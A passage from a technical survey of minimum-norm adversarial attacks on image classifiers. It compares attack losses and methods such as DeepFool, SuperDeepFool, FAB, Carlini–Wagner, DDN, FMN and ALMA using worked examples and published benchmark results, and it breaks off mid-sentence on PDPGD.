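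With more than two classes, cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified input than at a misclassified one, even when computed exactly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a general example, which can be illustrated with ten classes. At input A, the model assigns a probability of 0.11 to the true class, 0.09 to one rival and 0.10 to each of the other eight. At input B, it assigns 0.49 to the true class, 0.51 to one rival and zero to the others. The model classifies A correctly and B wrongly, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose A and miss the error. The logit margin ranks the two inputs correctly, since it is positive at A and negative at B.

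### Comparisons of losses

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses while designing an attack that minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the loss. They ran targeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 MNIST cases and recorded the average size of the successful changes. The table gives four of the losses, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
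|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Gap between class probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logit margin | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

The small perturbation sizes in the two middle rows are misleading because they leave out the many cases where the attack failed. Cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst of the seven losses, needed perturbations 25% to 29% larger than the logit-margin loss did, but it always succeeded, unlike the losses in those two rows.

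They attributed the difference to saturation. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, so its probability stayed flat for most of the way and then rose sharply. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large near the boundary, where it made the loss outweigh the size of the change.

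This explains the third row well but fits cross-entropy less well, although Carlini and Wagner apply it there too. A targeted attack lowers −ln p_t, where p_t is the target class's probability. In the two-class model, the derivative of that loss is almost exactly 1 at a gap of 20. Cross-entropy saturates at the start only when the attack raises the loss of the current class.

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for margins more explicitly. A model resists every change within a budget exactly when its logit margin stays positive for all of them, so the most damaging input is the one with the lowest margin. The true class's probability alone does not identify that input, as the ten-class example shows.

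Their attack also fixes the target. The ordinary margin compares the true class with whichever rival is highest at that moment, which may lead the search away from a class that would have worked better. The minimum-margin attack instead lowers z_y − z_t, where y is the true class, for one target t at a time. Gao and colleagues compared success rates with 20 gradient steps per run:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | Tiny ImageNet |
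|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 41.89% | 78.78% |
| Margin over the highest rival | 49.13% | 74.55% | 45.08% | 81.19% |
| Margin over each target in turn | 51.36% | 76.52% | 47.56% | 82.97% |

On CIFAR-10, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss added 0.9 percentage points, and trying each target separately added another 2.2. Separate targets require more runs, so some of the second gain may come from extra computation.

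More recent tests suggest the margin is a sensible default but not always the best choice. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 100-step attack with different losses on 30 defended models. One model's measured robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy but only 40.07% under the margin, so about 39% of the test images had looked safe only because cross-entropy was a poor loss for attacking that model. However, the margin gave the lower figure on only 18 of the 30 models, with cross-entropy lower on the other 12, usually by about a point or less.

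Yu and colleagues then kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits at every step, choosing the scale that minimized the effect of rounding errors. This gave a lower robust accuracy than the margin loss on every model but one of the 30, the model with the 39-point drop, where the two results differed by 0.05 points. Rescaled cross-entropy avoids saturation and uses every logit, whereas the margin loss uses only two.

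In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) returned to probabilities, defining the loss as the highest rival class's probability minus the true class's. On 29 adversarially trained models, this loss lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. The gains were largest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

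That seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, whose attack fooled a CIFAR-10 model on 5,219 test images with the logit margin and on 5,172 with the gap in probabilities. But their attack fixed the target class in each run, while the attack in the Xie study let it vary, and a loss that responds to every class may help when the target can change. The probability gap also saturates. In the two-class model, its derivative is only 4×10⁻⁹ at a logit gap of 20, so it may not work on very confident models even though it worked on adversarially trained ones.

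All of these later comparisons count successes within a fixed budget, so they show which loss finds more errors but not which finds the smallest change. One clear advantage of the logit margin for finding the smallest change is that it reaches zero exactly at the decision boundary.

### Picking the class to aim at

The target can matter more than the loss. In the 2016 comparison, attacks using the logit margin needed an average change of 1.94 for the easiest target and 3.47, or 79% more, for a random one. Switching from the margin to cross-entropy increased the average change by at most 29% for any given kind of target. An attacker who will accept any wrong class wants the easiest one, but finding it for certain means attacking every wrong class, which takes about a thousand attacks per image on ImageNet.

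A common shortcut is to try the most probable wrong classes first. Gao and colleagues attacked only the top three and stopped at the first success. On CIFAR-100, this succeeded 99.5% as often as attacking all 99 wrong classes and took 3% of the time. So the shortcut works well on average, but it can pick the wrong target for a particular input.

Suppose the current class has a logit of 5 and its two rivals have logits of 4 and 3. The class probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first rival looks like the better target. As in the linear case, though, the distance also depends on how fast each gap closes. If the gradient of the first gap has norm 1 and that of the second has norm 4, the estimates are:

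- first rival: (5 − 4) / 1 = 1
- second rival: (5 − 3) / 4 = 0.5

The less probable class is half as far away, which the probabilities cannot reveal because they contain no information about the gradients.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, used this estimate to rank targets for neural networks. MALT, short for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and computes for each class j

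(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖,

where y is now the predicted class. It then attacks the nine classes with the lowest scores in order and stops at the first success. Each attack is a run of APGD, a gradient method that adjusts its own step size, with the DLR loss. The word "mesoscopic" refers to the scale of the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. If the gradients turn a lot over that distance, a ranking computed at the starting point may be wrong by the time the search reaches the boundary.

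Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient turns in two robust models. It changed very little along random directions and noticeably more along adversarial ones, although the logits still followed their linear predictions fairly closely. They also proved that gradients stay nearly constant in certain directions, but only for two-layer networks with smooth activations and data confined to a flat subspace.

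They compared MALT with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks whose targeted parts choose nine classes by logit. The budgets were ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are the results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Robust accuracy, MALT | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (Wang) | 38.79% | 38.83% | 3.4× |
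| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (Cui) | 39.18% | 39.18% | 3.4× |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.84% | 59.90% | 5.2× |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.82% | 58.88% | 5.2× |

On all nine models, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on eight of the models it also succeeded on a few more. In two of these extra cases, the successful target classes had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks had never tried them. The extra successes are rare, though. The ImageNet test used 5,000 images, so a difference of 0.06 percentage points is three images.

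MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it drops AutoAttack's other attacks, and its ranking of target classes contributes little. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per image and AutoAttack 9,727, and a single gradient-free attack uses 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes. When Melamed and colleagues ran APGD on the Swin-L model with targets in order of logit, robust accuracy was 59.94%. This attack fooled five fewer images than MALT and only two fewer than all of AutoAttack. Replacing the DLR loss with cross-entropy raised robust accuracy to 60.52%, a bigger change than the ranking made.

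A fixed-budget test probably understates how much a good ranking helps someone looking for the smallest change. In the example with logits 5, 4 and 3, both rivals are within a budget of 1.2, so reaching either counts as a success, even though one is twice as far away. To measure the distance to the boundary, an attacker would have to continue after the first success, attack several of the best-ranked classes and keep the smallest change. The ranking should also match the norm. The formula that motivates MALT is for ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ change, the linear estimate divides by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference, which can put the classes in a different order.

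## Stepping to a linear approximation of the boundary

DeepFool, the 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats a network as linear near the current point, moves to where the linear distance formula predicts the boundary to be, and repeats. It reaches the boundary quickly, but often not at the nearest point. Two later attacks, SuperDeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), were designed to correct this.

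### DeepFool's steps

With two classes, the sign of a single score f decides the answer. At the current point xᵢ, DeepFool replaces f with its linear approximation, f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r, and takes the smallest ℓ2 change r that makes this zero:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The step has length |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖. DeepFool adds the step to xᵢ, computes a new gradient and repeats until the class changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

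With more classes, let c be the original class. For every rival k, DeepFool computes the logit gap g_k = z_k − z_c and its gradient w_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_c, both at xᵢ. As in the linear case, it picks the rival l with the smallest estimated distance |g_k| / ‖w_k‖ and steps straight to that rival's flat approximate boundary:

rᵢ = |g_l| w_l / ‖w_l‖²

DeepFool recomputes this ratio at every step, so its target class can change, whereas MALT uses the ratio only at the start, to rank target classes. For perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool divides by the ℓ1 norm of w_k instead and moves every entry by the same amount, rᵢ = |g_l| sign(w_l) / ‖w_l‖₁.

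These steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

### A worked example

For example, the boundary of f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 is an ellipse, and the starting point (2, 1) lies outside it with a score of 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. The gradient there is (2x₁, 8x₂) = (4, 8), with squared length 80, so the first step is −(4/80)(4, 8) = (−0.2, −0.4), which leads to (1.8, 0.6).

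| Step | Point reached | Score f | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 4 | |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.0375 | 0.113 |
| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

The steps converge to a point on the ellipse. Their total displacement is about (−0.273, −0.496), with length 0.566. The nearest boundary point is (1.665, 0.554), at a distance of 0.558, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 1.5% longer than the minimum.

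The shortest ℓ2 change that reaches a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so it lies along the gradient at the landing point. That gradient is about (3.45, 4.03), and DeepFool's displacement is about 12 degrees off its line, so it isn't the shortest. Most of the displacement comes from the first step, which followed the gradient at (2, 1), a noticeably different direction, and DeepFool doesn't correct earlier steps.

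In the two-class case, DeepFool is Newton's method for solving f = 0, which searches for a solution but not necessarily the one closest to the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

Newton's method does converge very fast once its steps are short, as the table shows. Suppose the gradient has length at least ζ and changes by at most β per unit of distance. The linear approximation is then wrong by at most β/2 times the square of the step, so each step is at most β/(2ζ) times the square of the one before. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses a bound of this kind to prove that DeepFool reaches the boundary when the boundary is close enough, but the proof does not cover the angle.

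### SuperDeepFool: turning the change towards the gradient

SuperDeepFool adds a projection to DeepFool. It first runs DeepFool until the class changes, giving a total change r, and computes the gradient w of the logit gap at the point reached. It then keeps only the part of r that lies along w:

r ← (r·w / ‖w‖²) w

SuperDeepFool projects DeepFool's perturbation r onto w, the normal to the boundary at DeepFool's endpoint. This gives the shortest change from the original input to the plane tangent to the boundary at that endpoint. If r makes an angle θ with the line of w, the projection multiplies its length by cos θ. The new point may no longer be on the boundary, so SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from there and alternates the two steps until a projected point has a new class.

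In the ellipse example, the first projection shortens the change from 0.566 to 0.554 and lands at (1.640, 0.579), slightly short of the boundary. Another run of DeepFool closes the gap. Each round then improves both the length and the angle:

| Boundary point reached | Length of change | Angle to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| After DeepFool | 0.5660 | 11.8° |
| After one projection and a return to the boundary | 0.5594 | 5.1° |
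| After two | 0.5580 | 2.1° |
| True minimum | 0.5578 | 0° |

A tangent to an ellipse stays outside it, so here each projected point keeps its original class and the loop would not stop by itself. An attacker has to cap the number of rounds and keep the last point that reached the boundary.

The projection leaves a boundary point unchanged if the perturbation meets the boundary there at a right angle, even when closer boundary points exist. On the earlier curve y = 2 − t²/2, for example, it would leave DeepFool's answer at (0, 2).

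Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other mixtures of the two operations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median change was 0.15 with plain DeepFool, 0.13 with one projection after every DeepFool step, 0.14 with three projections after every step, and 0.10 with one projection after each full DeepFool run. They suggest that repeated projections undo progress towards the boundary. Their analysis supports this, since projections alone either converge to a right angle or shrink the change to nothing.

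### FAB: staying near the original input

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, made two changes to DeepFool's step. First, their attack, FAB, finds the closest point that is both on the approximate boundary and within the valid range of inputs. DeepFool projects onto the approximate boundary and then clips any entry that has left the range, which can move the point off that boundary.

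The earlier linear example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at (3, 4), shows how clipping differs from exact projection when neither coordinate may be negative. The unrestricted ℓ1 projection is (3, −1). Clipping turns it into (3, 0), where the score is still 4. The exact projection is (5/3, 0), where the score is zero. For a point with d entries, computing the exact projection takes about as long as sorting d numbers. If no valid point reaches the approximate boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the valid range closest to it.

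The second change pulls each step towards the original input x. Write P for the projection onto the approximate boundary computed at the current point xᵢ. FAB projects both xᵢ and x onto it and takes a weighted average:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α P(x)

The weight α is dᵢ / (dᵢ + d₀), where dᵢ and d₀ are the distances of xᵢ and x from the approximate boundary. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, α is capped at 0.1 because the linear approximation is most accurate near xᵢ, and x may be much further away.

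From (1.8, 0.6) in the ellipse example, DeepFool's next point would be (1.732, 0.509). The point on the same line closest to the original input is (1.668, 0.557), which happens to be very near the true minimum. The weight formula gives 0.17, which exceeds the cap of 0.1, so FAB moves to 0.9 times DeepFool's point plus 0.1 times the closest point, or about (1.726, 0.514).

FAB steps slightly beyond the approximate boundary, by 5% in those tests, to help it cross the real one. When it finds a misclassified point, it records the point if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards x and continues, whereas DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point. At the end, FAB searches the straight line between x and its best point for a closer misclassified point. It can also restart from random points around x.

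Croce and Hein added these features to DeepFool separately and tested them on an MNIST model adversarially trained for ℓ∞. The pull towards x improved the results both with and without the backward move.

DeepFool and FAB require a lot of computation when there are many classes, because they need a gradient for each rival class they compare. Croce and Hein's targeted version of FAB uses only one rival class per run, but any misclassification still counts as a success. They included it in AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020).

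### Sizes and costs

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method and the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the signs of the loss gradient. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change as a share of the image's ℓ2 size, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network and data | DeepFool | Szegedy method | Fast gradient sign |
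|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 25% (over 4 s) | 100% (0.02 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) | 12% (0.18 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.8 s) | | 4.7% (0.08 s) |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Its changes were slightly smaller than those of the Szegedy method, and it took a small fraction of the time. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair, because that method used a single step size for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. The fast gradient sign method also suits ℓ∞ better than ℓ2, and DeepFool's advantage over it fell to a factor of roughly two to three when changes were measured in ℓ∞.

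DeepFool's changes were still far from minimal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that most of its changes on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 could be shortened by nearly 10% and still fool the network. Where the boundary is smooth, a minimal change is perpendicular to it, so the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient at the boundary should be 1. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 on the small network LeNet but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18. That corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so the change ran almost parallel to the boundary. SuperDeepFool raised the average to 0.72, or 44 degrees. Its changes may still be longer than necessary, but a low cosine does not prove this, because a minimal change need not be perpendicular to the boundary at a crease.

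They then compared median ℓ2 sizes on three networks. The numbers in brackets in the table are gradient computations per image. The ALMA attack balances the size of the change against misclassification.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
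| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool beats the next-best attack by only 0.01 in each column, but it computes far fewer gradients. The figures for DeepFool are less certain. Another test in the same paper gives 0.19 for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network, and 0.16 after searching the line back to the original image for the closest point that still fools the network. Since SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 even without that search, most of the improvement comes from a better direction.

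FAB's advantage over DeepFool was just as clear in Croce and Hein's tests. They averaged robust accuracy, which is lower for stronger attacks, over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps and moves the point back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

| Norm | DeepFool | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
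|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| ℓ1 | | 49.5% | 33.3% | 29.5% |

For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds with ten restarts and about ten times as long with a hundred. PGD took 31,900 seconds for ℓ∞ or ℓ2, because it had to run again at each budget. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD did slightly better than FAB in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but worse in ℓ1.

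### When linear steps fail

A linear step is only as accurate as the linear approximation over the length of that step. Suppose the score is 2 and the gradient has length 0.01. The formula then gives a step of length 200, far longer than the diagonal of the cube of valid CIFAR-10 images. Clipping the result to the valid range leaves a badly corrupted image, but the attack still counts as a success if the classifier gives that image a new label, which it may well do.

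This kind of failure shows clearly on one model in *AttackBench*, which is defended by k-winners-take-all. This defence keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the input can alter which activations survive, so the logits jump and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the next. In ℓ2, the original versions of DeepFool and FAB fooled this model on 92% and 94% of images. *AttackBench* also scores how close an attack's changes come in size to the smallest ones found by any attack, with 100% for a perfect match. Both attacks scored about 1%, while the best attack scored 96%. DeepFool used only four forward passes per image on average, so it must have made these large changes in a few very long steps.

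On three of the other four CIFAR-10 models, FAB scored between 94% and 97%. Foolbox's version of DeepFool succeeded on every image but scored between 27% and 67% on the same three models, so a high success rate is not evidence that the changes are small.

The k-winners-take-all result also limits Croce and Hein's claim that FAB is robust to gradient masking. Their reason is that multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither the approximate boundary nor the step. This invariance does protect FAB against saturation. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 90.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9%, and also increasing the step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB gave 0.3% without any adjustment. But this invariance does not help when the gradient points in a misleading direction.

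The linear approximation predicts a score of zero after every step, so an attacker can detect problems during the run by checking how much of the score remains. In the ellipse example, 17% of the score remained after the first step, 5.5% of that after the second and 0.4% after the third. If most of the score remains each time, or the steps do not get shorter, the approximation is not working. After the run, if the perturbation still works when shortened, it has overshot the boundary.

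These checks matter because researchers still use DeepFool to measure robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it to calculate what it calls worst-case robustness, including for defences that round an image's brightness values to fewer levels. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so DeepFool cannot compute a useful step unless the attacker substitutes an approximate gradient.

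FAB is also still used through AutoAttack, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). If FAB's linear steps fail, AutoAttack's other attacks may still succeed. The 2026 attack pool of Scionis and colleagues contains none of the three attacks described here, but one attack in it uses the linear estimate of the boundary distance to set its initial perturbation budget. It then shrinks the budget after each success and expands it after each failure.

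## Balancing the size of the change against misclassification

DeepFool and FAB step to where a linear approximation places the boundary. Other attacks take many small gradient steps and treat the minimum-norm problem as constrained optimisation. Gradient descent can't directly use the constraint that the class must change, because the predicted class stays the same until it suddenly switches and so provides no useful gradient. An attack can instead add a penalty for failing to change the class, restrict the perturbation to a sphere whose radius it adjusts, or adjust the penalty's weight as it runs.

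### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

The best-known penalty attack comes from Carlini and Wagner. For the ℓ2 norm, its untargeted version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, F(x + δ)),

where F is the logit margin and c is a positive constant. The second term is zero once the class has changed. (A targeted attack replaces F with the highest other logit minus the target's logit, and a separate confidence setting can push the result further past the boundary.)

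The earlier linear example shows what c does. The score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is 20 at the point (3, 4), and the weights are w = (3, 4). While the score is positive, the objective is ‖δ‖² + c(20 + w·δ). Its gradient, 2δ + cw, is zero at

δ = −cw/2.

This change has size 2.5c and leaves a score of 20 − 12.5c.

| c | Best change δ | Size | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 15 |
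| 0.8 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 10 |
| 1.2 | (−1.8, −2.4) | 3 | 5 |
| 1.6 | (−2.4, −3.2) | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | (−2.4, −3.2) | 4 | 0 |

If c is below 1.6, the penalty is too weak and the best change stops short of the boundary, so the class stays the same. At c = 1.6, the best change reaches the boundary and has size 4, the true distance. A larger c gives the same change, because moving further would increase the size while the penalty is already zero.

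The threshold for a linear classifier is 2f(x)/‖w‖², so it depends on both the input and the model, and doubling all the logits halves it. For a network, the attacker doesn't know the threshold in advance.

An attacker could pick a very large c in the linear case, but this works badly on a network because gradient descent doesn't find the exact minimum. With a large c, the first steps follow the penalty's gradient almost entirely, moving in whichever direction lowers the margin fastest at the start, and the search may then settle at a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes.

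Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the change found this way was within 5% of the best result for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. The search takes a lot of computation because each new value of c needs a fresh optimisation. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

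The binary search makes the attack insensitive to the scale of the logits. Carlini and Wagner used the attack against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the class probabilities of a first one. Their distilled network's logits were about 80 times larger than an ordinary network's, and gradients of cross-entropy rounded to zero, but the attack still succeeded on every image. For the easiest target, the average ℓ2 change rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation adds almost nothing, which is fair given how small 0.36 is, although the required change doubled on CIFAR-10.

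### Keeping the pixels valid

The simplest way to keep the altered image valid is to clip it after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum between steps. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, a pixel far beyond its limit has zero gradient because small changes to it have no effect.

Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variables. They write each pixel as

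xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

and optimise v, which can take any value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The drawback is that pixels near the limits respond slowly. If p is the pixel's value, its derivative with respect to v is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 in the middle of the range but only about 0.02 at p = 0.01.

Their own results give little reason to prefer the change of variables to clipping after each step. With the logit-margin loss and random targets on MNIST, the average perturbation was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The later attacks DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDGD all clip after each step.

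### Adjusting a radius instead of a penalty

How much does the right c vary? Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a range of more than 65,000 to 1. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no c. It fixes the size of the change at a radius ε and looks for the best direction, changing the radius as it goes. Each iteration does the following:

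1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy and take a step of length α along it: δ ← δ + αg/‖g‖₂.
2. If the current image is misclassified, shrink the radius: ε ← (1 − γ)ε. Otherwise enlarge it: ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
3. Rescale the change to the new radius, δ ← εδ/‖δ‖₂, and clip the pixels.

The step has a fixed length, so it works even if the cross-entropy gradients are tiny at the start, as long as they haven't rounded to zero. Rescaling the change δ removes the outward part of the step, so the step affects only the direction of δ. Where δ meets the boundary at a right angle, the gradient lies along δ and the direction stops changing.

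In the linear example, DDN moves straight toward the boundary from the first step, so only the radius has to adjust. With the paper's settings, ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, the radius first passes 4 after 29 iterations, at 4.12. The attack then alternates between success and failure. Each pair of one decrease and one increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful radius falls to 4.004 after another 22 iterations.

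A symmetric boundary can keep the attack from finding the smallest perturbation. On the earlier curve y = 2 − t²/2, a search that starts exactly at the origin heads straight for (0, 2) and never turns away. If it starts slightly to one side, each step past radius 1 turns it further, toward one of the true minima at distance 1.73. Carlini and Wagner suggest trying several random starting points for this kind of reason.

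Rony and colleagues compared the two attacks on undefended networks. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of successful changes, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. Every attack listed succeeded on at least 99% of images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 1.40 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| Carlini–Wagner, one fixed c | 1.59 (100) | 0.173 (91) | 0.986 (48) |
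| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 5% of the full Carlini–Wagner search on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took ten minutes, while the full search took 35 hours. The short Carlini–Wagner runs did worse than DDN, even though Rony and colleagues tuned them for each dataset and kept DDN's settings fixed.

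DeepFool had a smaller median change than DDN on ImageNet, 0.27 against 0.32, although it failed on 1.5% of images. DDN's median may be larger partly because DDN rounds the image to 256 brightness levels at every step. A change of size 0.27 spread evenly over the 268,203 entries of these images would alter each by about 0.0005, and rounding removes any alteration below about 0.002.

### Extending the idea to other norms

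DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* extends it to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. FMN treats the radius ε as an upper limit, so it leaves a change smaller than ε as it is, whereas DDN would stretch it to ε. Stretching is a particular problem for sparse changes because it hinders the search for a better set of entries to change.

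FMN uses the logit margin F as its loss. Its rule for the radius has three cases:

- If no image so far has been misclassified, ε ← ‖δ‖ + F/‖∇F‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. This is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.
- If an earlier image was misclassified but the current one isn't, ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
- If the current image is misclassified, ε becomes (1 − γ)ε or the size of the smallest successful change so far, whichever is smaller.

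FMN then takes a step of length α against the gradient of F, projects the change back into the ball of radius ε and clips the pixels. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest entries of δ and sets the rest to zero. α and γ shrink during the run, so the radius oscillates less and less around the boundary.

In the linear example, the first case immediately sets the radius to 0 + 20/5 = 4, whereas DDN needed 29 iterations. The attack can also start from an image of another class. It then searches the line between the two images for a point near the boundary before taking gradient steps.

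The better starting estimate doesn't always lead to a smaller change. On one MNIST model with a defence that bounds the effect of ℓ∞ changes, the median ℓ2 change was 0.94 for FMN and 0.79 for DDN, even with the best settings for each image. The paper suggests noisy gradients and flat regions around the inputs as the cause, and these would make a linear estimate unreliable.

### Finding the weight during the search

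The penalty method needs many runs because c stays fixed during each run. An older method from constrained optimisation treats the weight as another unknown. At the linear example's minimum, the gradient of ‖δ‖² balances 1.6 times the gradient of the score. This weight of 1.6 is the Lagrange multiplier, and an attack can approach it by raising the weight while the constraint fails and lowering it when the constraint holds by more than is needed.

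The weight μ starts at 0. For any μ, the change that minimises ‖δ‖² + μf is −μw/2. If the attacker repeatedly finds this change and adds 0.04 times the remaining score to μ, the weight goes from 0 to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, halving its distance from 1.6 each time. The size of the change goes from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. On a network, each exact minimisation would be a long search, so practical attacks update the change and the weight together.

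Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, built ALMA on this principle. It minimises D(x + δ, x) + P(y, ρ, μ), where D is the chosen distance and y is a rescaled logit margin, which is positive until the class changes. The penalty P is

- μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y is zero or positive,
- μy/(1 − ρy) if y is negative.

At every step, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current y and moves μ towards it:

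μ ← aμ + (1 − a) · ∂P/∂y.

Suppose μ and ρ are both 1. At y = 0.5, still on the original side of the boundary, the slope is 2.125, so the weight rises. At y = −0.5, across the boundary, the slope is 0.44, so the weight falls and the distance term can pull the image back. The constant a smooths these updates. On one MNIST image, the final change had size 1.71 with a = 0.9 and 2.13 without smoothing, because the unsmoothed weight kept spiking and pushing the image far across the boundary.

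The other parameter, ρ, makes the penalty steeper. ALMA checks every ten steps whether it has found a misclassified image. If it hasn't, and y has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, it increases ρ by 20%.

These updates don't require the distance to be a norm. Rony and colleagues also ran ALMA with LPIPS and with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. On CIFAR-10 with CIEDE2000, ALMA reached a median distance of 0.78 in 1,000 steps, while a Carlini–Wagner version reached 0.93 after more than 6,700. With LPIPS on the same dataset, the Carlini–Wagner version found smaller changes than ALMA but took a similarly large number of steps.

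### Separating the size term from the gradient step

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the same balancing as a game between two players. One player chooses the change to minimise

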